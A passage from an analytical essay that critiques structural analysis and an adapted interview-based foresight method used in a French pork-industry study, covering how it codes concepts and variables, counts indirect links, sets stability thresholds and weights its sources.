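Cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, produces sketches of scenarios instead of a ranking of variables. As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts list the possible states of each variable and judge how strongly each state promotes or inhibits each state of the others. They then calculate which combinations of states support one another. Unlike MICMAC, the method can account for whether an influence is positive or negative, but it requires many more judgements, since 50 variables with three states each make 150 states to compare. Analysts can also use the two methods in sequence. *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices* uses direct and indirect impacts to reduce a long list of factors to a few outside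 drivers, then applies cross-impact balances to derive four scenarios up to 2050.

### The defenders' reply

Arcade, Godet and their co-authors include a section on the limits of structural analysis, but it deals almost entirely with who sits in the group, how large it is and how long the work takes. They do not discuss matrix powers that vanish or alternate. They imply that the group should treat the output as material for discussion. It should "decipher, criticize and explore" the counterintuitive fifth of the results, which should include examining the links behind a strange rank. A group that looked into why B had risen would soon find the link to C and could decide whether it believed in that link, but a team that simply takes the top ten variables would not make this check.

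Arcade and colleagues are more direct about signs, delays and curved relationships. French researchers built models with all these refinements in the 1980s, but Arcade and colleagues say that the exercises "never proved of real interest", for three reasons. The information was hard to obtain, especially for qualitative factors. The number of assumptions grew so fast that a credible model could not include many more than 20 variables. And the models were better at tracing flows through a fixed network than at showing how the network itself might change, which is the main concern of la prospective. The first two reasons are convincing for a list of 50 variables. They are weaker once the group has cut the list to ten, because adding signs and delays is then practical and the group would learn far more from them than from another round of ranking.

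They defend simple grades on the grounds that the pattern of links matters more than their strength, so extra precision soon stops being worth the effort. The urban development matrix is a counterexample, though it is very small and most of its cells are filled. Godet advises running MICMAC several times, with and without the intensities, to see whether the ranking holds. The same check would work for single cells. A matrix of 51 variables has 2,550 cells off the diagonal, and an ordinary computer could change each of them in turn, recalculate the ranking and list the few links on which the top ten depends. The group could then spend its last meeting discussing those links.

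## Turning interviews and documents into criteria, concepts and variables

The French pork study behind the adapted method was part of SENTINEL, a research project that ran from 2020 to 2024 and aimed to give the pork industry new tests for chemical contaminants. According to *High-throughput screening tools for a reinforced chemical safety surveillance of food*, a summary by the funding agency ANR, food-safety authorities and companies need fast, cheap ways to monitor hazards throughout the food chain. Inspectors already have such tests for microbes.

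The project needed foresight because it also had to estimate how the new tests would affect the pork industry. Chaib, Thomopoulos and Macombe (2023) explain in *Structuring ontologies in a context of collaborative system modelling* that the team therefore needed a baseline of the industry's likely states if nobody introduced the tests. The team's slides of the same title use the example of detecting PCBs, contaminants found mainly in fat. A PCB test that suits a few very large slaughterhouses might not suit hundreds of small workshops, so its effects depend on which kind of industry exists when it is introduced.

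The horizon was three to five years, though Chaib and colleagues also write of "the next 5 years". That is a short horizon for la prospective, which often looks decades ahead. Most of today's pig barns will still be standing in five years, so interviewees may well have treated slowly changing factors as fixed.

### Choosing the sources

*Scénarios possibles d’évolution de la filière porcine française* (Chaib, Macombe and Thomopoulos, 2023) is based on 12 interviews and 9 documents. The interviews were held remotely in 2021 and lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. They were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer brought a list of topics but let each person choose the order and the words.

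The choice of people matters more for interviews than for a group session, where participants can raise what others have forgotten. More than 55% of French pigs come from the west of the country, where farming is very intensive. Chaib and colleagues say the leading firms and farmers share a belief in efficiency, cost control and technical skill, and find it very difficult to imagine other ways of working. They warn that consulting only these people would probably produce disappointing scenarios.

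To spread the interviews more widely, they used a scheme that the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published in 1997. It sorts stakeholders by power (the ability to impose one's will on others), legitimacy (whether people accept the stakeholder's claim as proper) and urgency (whether the claim is pressing). A supermarket chain that can dictate prices has power. Residents who want to stop a new pig farm before it gets its permit may have little power, but their claim is urgent and many people would call it legitimate. A stakeholder can have one, two or all three attributes, which gives 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 types.

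The companion paper, *Structuring ontologies from natural language for collaborative scenario modeling in agri-food systems*, confirms that the 21 sources cover all seven types. The team does not publish which source belongs to which type, so outsiders cannot check this.

Covering all seven types is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The team reported full coverage in an interim paper, Chaib, Macombe and Thomopoulos (2021), *Adaptation of a Participatory System-Modeling Method to the Constraints of Remote Working*, after analysing only five interviews and two documents. If those seven sources were the ones checked, each type rested on a single source. None of the seven sources mentioned energy prices, even though feed makes up 60% of the cost of a pig, cereals make up 70–80% of the feed, and cereal prices follow the price of oil.

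The researchers saw the gap but were unsure how to close it. They could look for interviewees likely to bring up oil, but they would then be choosing respondents to fit their own view of what mattered. Energy reached the final list of variables after they added 14 more sources. In the later paper, Chaib and colleagues argue that a key issue is "highly unlikely" to go unmentioned by everyone, because the interviewees come from different groups. Their experience with energy prices is a counterexample, although 21 sources are clearly safer than seven.

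### Why a document counts as an interview

The researchers added documents to cover topics the interviews might miss and to bring in facts about the industry. They handled each document the same way as a transcript, extracting its phrases and drawing a map of the influences it describes.

The nine documents vary widely in length and type. Three are 2021 articles by the same journalist in the trade magazine *Porcmag*. The longest is a 222-page report by the think tank The Shift Project on the carbon transition. The others are a parliamentary report on nitrite salts in food (105 pages), a study of public controversies over livestock farming (87 pages), the industry body INAPORC's plan for the sector (40 pages), a network analysis of European pork trade, and an international comparison of production costs.

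Treating the documents as interviews is convenient, but an interviewee answers questions about the future of French pork, while each document covers whatever its author set out to study. A parliamentary report on nitrites will yield many phrases about nitrites even if the industry's future hardly depends on them. The team also can't question a document about what it left out, or use it to answer the questionnaire that later checked the results. Even when all sources are treated the same way, a text that describes more links has more effect, because the later calculation adds up the links from every source.

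Chaib and colleagues call the documents factual in one place and "opinion papers" in another, and each description fits part of the collection. The difference matters less in this method than it would elsewhere, because a criterion records only that a source raised a point. A statistic on feed costs and a farmers' leader's complaint about prices are therefore listed in the same way.

### Extracting the criteria

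The researchers first transcribe the recorded interviews. They then copy out every word or phrase in the transcripts and documents that bears on how the industry may develop. These words and phrases are the criteria. At this stage, phrases from different sources count as different criteria even if they obviously mean the same thing.

Copying phrases word for word preserves the interviewees' wording but doesn't settle where a phrase begins and ends. In an invented example, a farmer says that "wages and new buildings are killing the small farms". One coder might treat the whole clause as a single criterion, while another might treat "wages", "new buildings" and "killing the small farms" as three. The published papers give no rule for such cases.

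The total number of criteria also differs between the papers. Chaib and colleagues report 651 in their main paper, while the companion paper gives 626, and neither mentions the difference. Perhaps the team removed duplicates or split some phrases. The gap is only about 4%, and both papers give the same numbers of concepts and variables, so it probably had no effect on the results, but readers cannot reconstruct the first step exactly.

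### Merging criteria into concepts

Next, the researchers merge criteria that express the same idea into one concept. The companion paper advises waiting until all the interviews are finished, because it is easier to see which phrases belong together when they can all be compared.

The main paper states the result formally. Let *C* be the set of all concepts. The denominations of a concept *c* are

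*C*<sub>*c*</sub> = {*c*′ ∈ *C* | *c*′ ≼ *c*},

where *c*′ ≼ *c* means that *c*′ is either a synonym of *c* or something more specific. In words, a concept is the collection of all the phrases that sources use for it or for a special case of it. "Labour cost" might collect "what we pay our workers", which is a synonym, and "weekend wages", which is narrower.

All the concepts together form an ontology, a term from computer science for an organised vocabulary. It has two parts:

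Ω = {*C*, *R*},

where *R* is the set of relations between the concepts. Only two relations count here, synonymy and specialisation. The statement that one thing influences another is not part of the ontology, and the researchers record it separately on a cognitive map for each source.

If the names of two concepts *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are equivalent, they are merged by setting *c*<sub>1</sub> = *c*<sub>2</sub>, which shortens the list by one. This is harmless for true synonyms, but merging names that are only similar can join concepts that differ, because equality is transitive and similarity of meaning is not. A coder who merges "animal welfare" with "animal health", and later "animal health" with "fewer antibiotics", has also equated welfare with fewer antibiotics, even though a sick pig may need antibiotics. Concepts in the pork study contain about four criteria on average,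 which leaves little room for such chains of merges, but the largest contains 24.

Even small merges call for judgement. In the main paper's example, "informing consumers about products" and "informing consumers about farming" could become one concept. They differ in meaning, since a label on a packet of ham does the first and an open day at a farm does the second. The team had kept them separate in the interim list.

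### Grouping concepts into variables

A variable groups concepts that refer to the same general theme. The papers' standard example is "production costs", which includes the concepts "labour cost" and "need for investments". Another is "social acceptability", which includes the refusal of new pig farms near houses and criticism of livestock farming's environmental effects.

This grouping is much looser than the previous one. Labour cost is part of production costs, whereas a need for investments is a reason why costs may rise. Criticism of pollution is a sign of lower social acceptability, not a part or kind of it. The formal definition includes only synonymy and specialisation, so a coder cannot use it to decide where a concept belongs. The researchers instead group concepts that they think are about the same subject.

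The interim paper and the later ones together show how the list developed as sources came in. (In the interim paper the team called the items "variables" at every level, so the table uses the later terms.)

| | Interim analysis | Final analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 7 | 21 |
| Criteria | 204 | 626 or 651 |
| Concepts | 78 | 169 |
| Variables | 10 | 12 |

Three times as many sources produced about three times as many criteria, roughly twice as many concepts and only two more variables. The concepts had not reached what qualitative researchers call saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new, because the last 14 sources added a net 91 concepts, or between six and seven each. The number of variables looks far more settled. That may be because the first seven sources already covered the main themes, or because the researchers wanted a short list and widened the existing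 headings to fit new material.

There is some sign of widening. The table below pairs each variable on the interim list with its closest equivalent on the final one.

| Interim list | Final list |
|---|---|
| Social acceptability | Social acceptability |
| Ultra-processed product | Process of production and transformation |
| Way of consuming | Consumption modes |
| Food prices | Production costs; product prices |
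| Technical and technological progress | Technical and technological progress |
| Access to the international market | Market access |
| Profession | Evolution of job attractiveness |
| Institutional support | Institutional context |
| Methanization (making biogas from manure) | Energy consumption |
| Communication between and within groups | Communication |
| – | Value-chain structure |

"Ultra-processed product" became production and processing as a whole, and biogas became energy. Splitting food prices into what farmers spend and what shoppers pay was an obvious improvement. The new variable, value-chain structure, covers the number, size and location of farms. The interim list had placed "expansion of farms" under technical progress, as an example of excessive use of technology, presumably because it had no better heading. How a coder classifies a concept depends partly on which headings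 exist at the time.

The meaning of a heading can also shift after coding. In the main paper, value-chain structure can take two values, "restructuring and improving the sector" or "no structural changes". In the French account of 2023, the same variable describes the sector's distribution across the country, and the sector either spreads over the whole territory or stays concentrated in the west. A restructuring that merged small farms into larger ones within Brittany would count as a change under the first definition but not under the second. Godet's glossary, with an agreed definition for each variable, is meant to prevent such shifts, but the published papers don't contain one.

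### Finding the modalities

The researchers look among the concepts they have already collected for each variable's modalities, which are its possible values in a scenario. They try to limit each variable to two modalities, because every extra one multiplies the number of scenarios.

Formally, each variable *v* corresponds to a concept *c* in the ontology, and its modalities are the concepts strictly more specific than *c*. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because "labour cost" is more specific than "production costs" but is not a value that production costs can take. The team's modalities for this variable are "production costs mastered" (under control) and "fluctuating production costs". The choice of modalities therefore depends mostly on a practical instruction that the main paper adds: researchers should keep the concepts that describe characteristics of the variable, and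 may rebuild a modality in simpler words from what a source implied.

Even so, the two values for production costs do not cover every case, because costs that rise steadily and predictably are neither under control nor fluctuating.

The fullest worked example is social acceptability. The researchers put the concepts from the interviews in one column and looked for their opposites, as in this shortened and reworded version:

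| Concepts from the interviews | Opposites |
|---|---|
| No production of any kind close to homes | Neighbours put up with pig farms |
| Wish for more local supply chains, with few steps between farm and shopper | Acceptance of today's long supply chains |
| Complaints about environmental damage from livestock; stricter environmental rules | A better image for the sector as it is |
| Demands for better animal welfare; reducing the use of inputs for human health | Status quo |
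| Complaints that processed meat is unhealthy; worries about tracing where meat comes from | Acknowledgement that the meat is already good |

Each column then became one modality. In the first, "rejection of the current model of pig production", society demands major change to protect animal welfare, the environment and public health, nobody can open a new pig farm, and short supply chains grow as long ones decline. In the second, "consensus about an improved model", the industry makes some adjustments, such as spreading manure over more land and turning the surplus into biogas, and reaches an agreement with the public.

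The full table has 12 concepts in the first column and only 5 in the second. Chaib and colleagues state that they spelled out some of the entries themselves, based on what interviewees had said. They contributed most to the second modality. Its column contains "status quo", although its name refers to an "improved model". Its description also includes manure and biogas measures that do not appear in the column. It may still be a sensible description of a compromise.

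The first modality combines demands that need not go together. People might insist on better animal welfare and still buy pork from a supermarket with a long supply chain, or accept large farms anywhere except next to their own house. Because each variable has only two values, the scenarios cannot distinguish these cases.

A more awkward problem is that "reduce the use of inputs for human health" was one of two items that stood for *tolerance* of pig farming in the interim paper, while almost the same phrase stands for *rejection* in the final table. Both readings make sense. People may accept the industry more readily if it cuts antibiotics and additives, but people who demand such cuts are unhappy with the industry as it is. The phrase alone is not enough to tell which the speaker meant, and the same researchers changed their minds once they had more material.

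### Concepts that belong to several variables

Most concepts belong to one variable, but the companion paper allows a concept to belong to two or more, depending on what the source meant by it. This is reasonable linguistically. For example, "negative media gaze" plausibly concerns the acceptability of pig farming, the image of processed meat and the amount of pork people eat, and the interim paper lists it under all three.

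Listing an item under more than one variable is fairly common. The appendix to the interim paper has 93 entries but only 76 different items. Fourteen items (18%) appear more than once, 11 of them under two variables and 3 under three. Social acceptability has the most overlap, with 9 of its 13 items also listed under other variables, 6 of them under "way of consuming".

This causes difficulties when the researchers count links. To find how strongly one variable acts on another, they add up the links between their concepts. The formula in the main paper uses var(*c*), "the variable" that concept *c* belongs to, so it assumes there is only one. If a concept belongs to several, the simplest reading is that each of its links counts once for every variable it belongs to. An arrow from "negative media gaze" to "decrease in the number of breeders" then becomes three links, one from each of its three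 variables to the variable about jobs. An arrow between two concepts that each belong to three variables would become nine links.

An overlap can also turn a one-way influence into a mutual one. "Environmental impact of pork meat" and "reinforcement of environmental requirements" both appear under social acceptability (A) and way of consuming (C). If a source states that the first leads to the second, that single influence produces four links between variables (A to A, A to C, C to A and C to C). Even if the researchers discard the two links that stay within one variable, the matrix shows A and C acting on each other, though the source described an influence in only one direction.

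This error matters because the adapted method selects key variables on influence and dependence together, and a false loop raises both scores for both variables. Social acceptability and way of consuming were both key variables in the interim ranking. Many other links contributed to that result, so the overlap may not have decided it, but readers cannot tell from the published figures.

A simple fix would be to divide each arrow's weight equally among its links. The four links above would then count for a quarter each, so the source's one statement would count only once. The team could also rerun the ranking with every concept assigned only to its best variable and see which results change.

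### What a second team might find

Chaib and colleagues acknowledge that the coding depends on the coder, calling it "a subjective analysis of the interviews and the documents". They rely on several researchers and experts to take part in the merging and validate each step. None of the papers reports how many people coded, how often they disagreed, how they settled disagreements, or any measure of agreement between coders.

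Validation by a colleague is useful for catching obvious mistakes. But a reviewer who is shown a finished grouping tends to ask whether it is acceptable, and many different groupings would be. Independent coding is a harder test because two people sort the same material without seeing each other's work, then compare their results.

Apart from this, the procedure is much like ordinary qualitative research. Social scientists who analyse interviews also label passages, often in the speaker's own words, then group the labels into categories and the categories into themes. Many write a codebook that defines each category and gives examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. They have two people code a sample of the transcripts, and revise the definitions until the two agree well enough.

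The usual measure of agreement corrects for luck. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the coders agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Imagine that two people each assign the 169 concepts to the 12 variables and agree on 70% of them, when chance alone would give 10%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.67. A common convention for such coefficients treats 0.8 as good and values between about 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions only.

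The earlier step, from criteria to concepts, needs a different measure because the coders have no fixed headings to agree on. A team can instead count the pairs of criteria that both coders put in the same concept or both kept apart. The 626 criteria form 195,625 pairs, and any sensible coding keeps nearly all of them apart. If every concept held about four criteria, two coders who never put the same pair together would still agree on about 99% of the pairs. A raw percentage would therefore be meaningless, and the team should use a measure corrected for chance, such as the adjusted Rand index.

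Some qualitative researchers reject these statistics because they regard coding as interpretation, in which a second reader may legitimately see something else. Chaib and colleagues take a similar position. They cite the management scholar Pierre Cossette's view that nobody can approach reality without their own cognitive structure, and say that this subjectivity is what interests them. Their argument works well for the interviewees, who are interviewed because their perceptions differ, but not for the coders, whose job is to report those perceptions. It is also hard to reconcile with the next step of the method, which turns the coding into counts and applies a cut-off to them. Researchers who want a precise threshold need to know how much the counts would change if somebody else had done the coding.

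The best guess is that a second team would find similar themes but divide them up differently. In a 1997 test by David Armstrong and colleagues, six researchers separately identified themes in the transcript of one focus group. They agreed closely on the basic themes, but each organized them differently. The pork study suggests the same. Animal welfare, recruitment, costs and pollution are so plain in the material that any competent reader would pick them out. But the team changed several headings between its interim and final lists, and got 16 variables instead of 12 when it recoded the texts with the MyChoice tool.

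The way a team groups concepts into variables can change which variables rank as most influential, because a broad variable contains more concepts and so collects more links. Suppose 12 variables have a total influence of 240, an average of 20, and social acceptability scores 36. A second team might split social acceptability into three variables, the environment, animal welfare and public health, with 12 links each. The total is still 240, but there are now 14 variables and the average is about 17. None of the three reaches that average, so a subject that was well above it drops from the top of the list, although the interviewees said exactly the same things.

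The classic method has the same weakness, but there the people who know the industry argue about the headings themselves. In the adapted method, interviewees later received a questionnaire listing the variables and their modalities. They could use it to judge how important each heading was, but not whether the researchers had put their words under the right one.

A reliability check would take much less work than the coding. An outsider could sort the 169 concepts under the 12 headings in a day or so, and a second coder could extract criteria from three or four of the transcripts. According to the companion paper, the raw data are available on request, so another team could still run this check for the pork study.

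## Combining the interviews into one ranking

After sorting phrases into concepts and variables, the researchers need to know which variables influence which others. Because there is no group to agree on the links, they count the influences each source describes, add up the counts, and use the totals to identify the key variables.

### From a map to a matrix

The researchers draw a cognitive map for each source. The map is a diagram of the source's concepts, with an arrow for each influence the interviewee or author describes. In one interview about pork, an arrow runs from "structural transformation" to "informing consumers about products", because the interviewee thought a reorganised industry could communicate better. The study produced 21 of these maps.

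Chaib and colleagues describe the next steps in both an open-archive manuscript and the published article, Chaib (2022), but some of the formulas differ. The formulas below follow the published article, apart from one misprint.

For source *i*, let *n*<sub>*cc*′*i*</sub> = 1 if the map has an arrow from concept *c* to concept *c*′, and 0 if it does not. The researchers replace each concept with its variable and count the arrows from variable *v* to variable *v*′:

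*n*<sub>*vv*′*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*c* in *v*, *c*′ in *v*′</sub> *n*<sub>*cc*′*i*</sub>.

This gives one square matrix per source. An invented interview with six arrows shows the conversion.

| Arrow on the map | Link between variables |
|---|---|
| Labour cost → expansion of farms | Production costs → value-chain structure |
| Need for investments → expansion of farms | Production costs → value-chain structure |
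| Price of feed → expansion of farms | Production costs → value-chain structure |
| Expansion of farms → refusal of pig farms near houses | Value-chain structure → social acceptability |
| Expansion of farms → criticism of environmental impact | Value-chain structure → social acceptability |
| Refusal of pig farms near houses → fewer breeders | Social acceptability → job attractiveness |

The matrix for this interview has a 3, a 2 and a 1, and zeros everywhere else. A variable's direct influence is the number of arrows that leave its concepts, and its direct dependence is the number that reach them:

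*I*<sup>d</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) = Σ<sub>*c* in *v*</sub> Σ<sub>*c*′</sub> *n*<sub>*cc*′*i*</sub>  and  *D*<sup>d</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) = Σ<sub>*c* in *v*</sub> Σ<sub>*c*′</sub> *n*<sub>*c*′*ci*</sub>.

The 3 in this matrix means that the interviewee named three kinds of cost and the coder kept them apart. If the coder had merged them into one concept, the cell would hold a 1. The number therefore does not measure how strongly costs affect the structure of the industry. An interviewee's central argument also counts the same as a passing remark.

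Taken literally, the formulas count arrows between two concepts of the same variable, such as an arrow from pollution complaints to stricter environmental rules, which both belong to social acceptability. Each of these arrows adds 1 to both the variable's influence and its dependence, so a broad variable could move towards key status without acting on anything else in the system. Godet leaves the diagonal of his matrix empty, so he does not count a variable's effect on itself.

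The manuscript also allows an arrow to have the value −1 but does not define it. Presumably it was meant for influences that reduce something, as when robots reduce the number of jobs. But positive and negative values cancel out when added, so a variable with three positive and three negative arrows would have a direct influence of zero, the same as a variable that acts on nothing. The manuscript takes the absolute value of direct dependence only after adding the values, which is too late to prevent the cancelling, and does not take it for direct influence. The published article allows only 0 and 1 and drops the absolute value. Both versions report the same key variables and neither explains the change, so readers cannot tell whether any map contained a −1.

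### Indirect links and the minimum rule

The researchers next look for first-order indirect links, which pass through exactly one intermediate variable. The number of indirect links from *v* to *v*′ is

*I*<sup>in</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*v*, *v*′) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> min(*n*<sub>*vzi*</sub>, *n*<sub>*zv*′*i*</sub>),

where *z* runs over the possible intermediates. Each path counts as the smaller of its two link counts. In the team's own example, one source has 5 links from technical progress (E) to social acceptability (A) and 6 from social acceptability to consumption modes (C). The minimum of 5 and 6 is 5, so there are 5 indirect links from E to C through A.

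MICMAC uses matrix multiplication, which would give 5 × 6 = 30. Under the minimum rule, the largest indirect total for any variable in any source was only 25.

Multiplication assumes that any of the 5 arriving links can continue along any of the 6 departing ones, which is correct if they all meet at the same concept. The minimum rule assumes that each link can be used only once, so 5 arriving links pair with 5 departing ones and the sixth is left over. The papers give no reason for preferring the minimum rule.

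Neither rule checks whether the arrows meet. Suppose the 5 links from technical progress all end at "animal welfare requirements", while the 6 links to consumption all start from "concerns about traceability". Both concepts belong to social acceptability, but no chain on the map connects technical progress to consumption through them. The correct count is 0, and in other maps it could be anything up to 30. The invented interview has examples on both sides:

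| Path | Chains on the map | Minimum rule | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs → structure → acceptability | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Structure → acceptability → jobs | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The researchers could avoid this choice by counting the chains on the map before grouping the concepts into variables. This means multiplying the table of concepts by itself, which takes a computer well under a second for 169 concepts.

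The minimum rule has a practical advantage when sources differ in length. If one source contains twice as many links as another for every pair of variables, it gets twice as many indirect links under the minimum rule and four times as many under multiplication. Stopping at one intermediate variable also avoids rankings that never settle, since there are no higher powers of the matrix to calculate. However, it misses variables that matter only through longer chains.

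Counting just one step of indirect links can be enough to make a variable stand out. In the five-variable system used earlier to explain MICMAC, B had one link in and one link out but was the only route to C. Adding direct and first-order indirect links gives B a score of 4 for influence and 4 for dependence, against an average of 3.8 for both. B is the only variable above both averages.

The adapted method adds the two kinds of link with equal weight:

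*I*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) = *I*<sup>d</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) + *I*<sup>in</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*v*)  and  *D*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) = *D*<sup>d</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) + *D*<sup>in</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*v*).

The second formula in the published article has a misprint. It gives the indirect term twice and omits the direct one, so anyone who followed it would ignore direct dependence. The manuscript has the correct formula.

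Both versions add to the confusion with a statement in a table that the researchers "do not account for the indirect links". In the detailed description, the researchers do calculate these links, and they later use their maximum. The statement is probably left over from the 2021 interim analysis, which used only direct links.

For the invented interview, the totals are as follows.

| Variable | Direct influence | Indirect influence | Total | Direct dependence | Indirect dependence | Total |
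|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value-chain structure | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Social acceptability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Job attractiveness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average is 2.25 for both influence and dependence, so value-chain structure is the only key variable for this interviewee. The team calls it a "partial" key variable because it comes from one source.

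### Adding up the sources

To get from 21 partial results to one, the researchers add the scores:

*I*(*v*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *I*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*)  and  *D*(*v*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *D*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*).

The chart plots the 12 variables by influence and dependence, with a line at the average of each. Influence is on the horizontal axis, the reverse of Godet's usual layout. Variables above both averages are key. The others are entry variables (mainly influential), output variables (mainly dependent) or excluded variables (neither).

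Adding up the interviews hides disagreements about links that people in a group session would have to settle. If one interviewee thinks automation will attract young workers to pig farming and another thinks it will drive them out, each adds a link from technical progress to job attractiveness, and the total is the same as if they had agreed. An interviewee who denies that the link exists adds nothing, just like one who never mentioned it.

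Experts often disagree about links. Lavin and Giabbanelli (2017) describe a fuzzy cognitive map of the causes of obesity, in which each arrow has a strength, and experts' assessments differed significantly on a third of the links. They also describe an extension that gives every link a range instead of a single number. The pork team could more simply report how many sources contributed to each cell. A total of 12 looks like a shared view if it comes from 12 sources with one link each, but it might also come from two sources with six each.

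The researchers calculate indirect links within each source before adding the sources together, and this order also affects the result. Suppose one document has 3 links from energy to production costs, and one interview has 3 links from production costs to value-chain structure. Neither source contains the whole chain, so the adapted method gives no indirect link from energy to value-chain structure. Adding the matrices first would give an indirect link of 3 under the minimum rule.

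Perusich, writing about fuzzy cognitive maps, counts such chains among the benefits of merging different experts' maps. Merging often produces unexpected inferences, because it creates causal chains and feedback that no single map contained. Godet wants something similar from structural analysis. There is a case for the team's order, since two people may mean different things by "production costs" and a chain built from both may be one that neither believes. But the team chose the scenario method partly to reach conclusions that no participant had thought of, and its order of calculation rules out one way of reaching them. Running the calculation both ways would show which variables rank higher because of the extra chains.

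### The instability zone

With only 21 sources, a variable just above average might drop below it after one more interview. With hundreds of interviews, the team argues, a single addition would hardly matter. To get similar stability from fewer, it sets aside any variable that lies too close to an average line. The instability zones are

*Z*<sub>influence</sub> = average influence ± (*R*<sup>D</sup><sub>max</sub> + *R*<sup>IN</sup><sub>max</sub>)

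and the same for dependence. *R*<sup>D</sup><sub>max</sub> is the highest direct influence or dependence that any variable has in a single source, and *R*<sup>IN</sup><sub>max</sub> is the highest indirect score. The researchers update both after each interview. For the full pork study the maxima were 11 and 25, so a variable must be more than 36 links above both averages to count as a "stabilized" key variable.

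Under this rule, a key variable is more than 36 links above the average, so one more interview would not bring it below the average. In the worst case, the new interview would add nothing to that variable and 36 links, the maximum so far, to each of the other eleven. The average would then rise by 11 × 36 / 12 = 33 links. The rule could fail if a new source gave higher scores than any before it.

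The rule also guarantees that no stabilized key variable in the pork study owes its place to a single source, however long that source was, though the team does not mention this. If the researchers dropped one of the existing sources, a variable could lose at most 36 links. In that case the average would fall by at least 3, so the variable's lead would again shrink by no more than 33.

This stability is much weaker than the word suggests, because the zone protects against a change in only one interview, while another team would have chosen largely different people and documents. If a variable's lead over the average varied from source to source with a standard deviation of 10 links, the standard deviation of its total lead over 21 independent sources would be 10 × √21, or about 46 links. That is larger than the margin of 36, so a variable could pass the team's test while being less than one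 standard deviation above the average.

The researchers could address this with a resampling test. They would draw 21 sources at random from their own 21, allowing repeats, recalculate the chart, and do this several thousand times to see how often each variable came out as key. The percentages would not be true probabilities, because the sources are not a random sample of the industry, but a variable that was key in 95% of the draws would deserve more trust than one that was key in 60%.

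### The four key variables

Four variables pass the test. Chaib and colleagues list them in order of decreasing influence:

1. job attractiveness, meaning whether people want to work in the industry;
2. social acceptability;
3. technical and technological progress;
4. value-chain structure.

Production costs are a stabilized output variable: many of the factors the sources discuss affect costs, but the sources attribute comparatively few effects to them. This is a little surprising in an industry where high costs drive farmers out. It may partly reflect how people talk, since interviewees asked about costs tend to explain what causes them.

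Market access and institutional context fall inside the instability zone. The manuscript describes such variables as "key variables which cannot be stabilized", so both apparently scored above average for influence and dependence. The team reallocated them as probable outputs. Presumably their influence was closer to the average than their dependence was, so if they left the key sector, they would most likely become outputs. But another interview might also have moved them further into the key sector, so "undecided" would be a more accurate label. Keeping them as key variables would have quadrupled the number of scenario combinations, because it would have added two variables with two modalities each.

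Chaib, Macombe and Thomopoulos (2022), in *Designing the Future of Agri-Food Chains*, place four of the remaining variables in the excluded sector: production and processing, consumption modes, communication, and product prices. Energy also scored low on both measures, although the researchers had expected it to be key.

The interim result from 2021 was rather different. With seven sources and direct links only, Chaib and colleagues found that the key variables were social acceptability, way of consuming, technical progress and access to the international market. Only social acceptability and technical progress were still key variables in the final result. Way of consuming moved to the excluded sector, market access became unstable, and job attractiveness rose to first place. Value-chain structure had not been on the 2021 list. Between the two results, the team tripled the number of sources,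 added indirect links, changed some of the variables and introduced the instability zone, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered most. Recalculating the final data with direct links only would at least isolate the effect of the minimum rule.

The high rank of technical progress also shows that the chart measures perceived influence. The researchers think it ranks highly because people in the industry see technology as a last resort and "believe" that it can save them, which the researchers doubt. The score records how often people connect technology with other changes, so it is better evidence of what they expect than of what will shape the industry.

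### When one source outweighs several

A source's weight in the total is the number of links it contains, so one long report can outweigh several short interviews.

In an invented example, five short interviews each contain the same three links: from costs to jobs, from jobs to structure, and from structure back to costs. One long report covers other subjects and contains six links from public image to regulation, six from regulation to technology, and six from technology back to public image.

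In each interview, costs, jobs and structure each have a direct influence of 1 and an indirect influence of 1, so each scores 10 over the five interviews. In the report, image, regulation and technology each have 6 direct and 6 indirect links, so each scores 12. The dependence scores are the same. The average is 11, so the report's three variables count as key, while the three that five of the six sources agree on are left out.

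The instability zone catches this mistake here. The maxima are 6 and 6, so the zone extends 12 links on either side of the average, and no variable is stabilized. But the zone does not catch the mistake when long sources are common. If there were 12 interviews and 9 documents, as in the pork study, with the same invented contents, the interviews' subjects would score 24 and the reports' subjects 108. The average would be 66, and the zone would run from 54 to 78. The reports' subjects would then be stabilized key variables, although they are absent from most of the sources.

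The actual documents are less extreme than this, since three of the nine are magazine articles. The maxima of 11 and 25 also mean that even the longest report added no more than 36 links to any variable's influence. The team does not publish the number of links in each source, so readers cannot tell how unequal the sources were. The interim analysis gives one reason to suspect that a single source had a large effect. Three of the four key variables for all seven sources together were social acceptability, way of consuming and technical progress, and these were also partial key variables in one document on the French pork industry. Chaib and colleagues reply that a partial key variable does not always become a global one. That is true, but it does not show whether this document reflected the general view or largely produced the result.

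A weighted average would make the sources' influence explicit. *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures* (Panda and Kosko, 2024) combines experts' maps this way, with weights that add up to 1. For the pork data, equal weights alone would not change the ranking, because they would only divide every total by 21. The researchers would first have to scale the sources so that the links in each add up to the same total. In the example with 12 interviews and 9 reports, each of a source's three subjects would then get a third of a unit. Each subject from the interviews would score 4 and each subject from the reports would score 3, so the order would reverse.

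Scaling would also make each link in a source with only three links count for far more than a link in a detailed one. A careful interviewee who describes the whole industry would influence the ranking no more than someone who talks only about wages. Neither weighting is obviously right, but the choice would hardly matter if the same four variables ranked highest under both. Separate rankings for the interviews and the documents would be just as easy to produce.

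### Links that nobody mentioned

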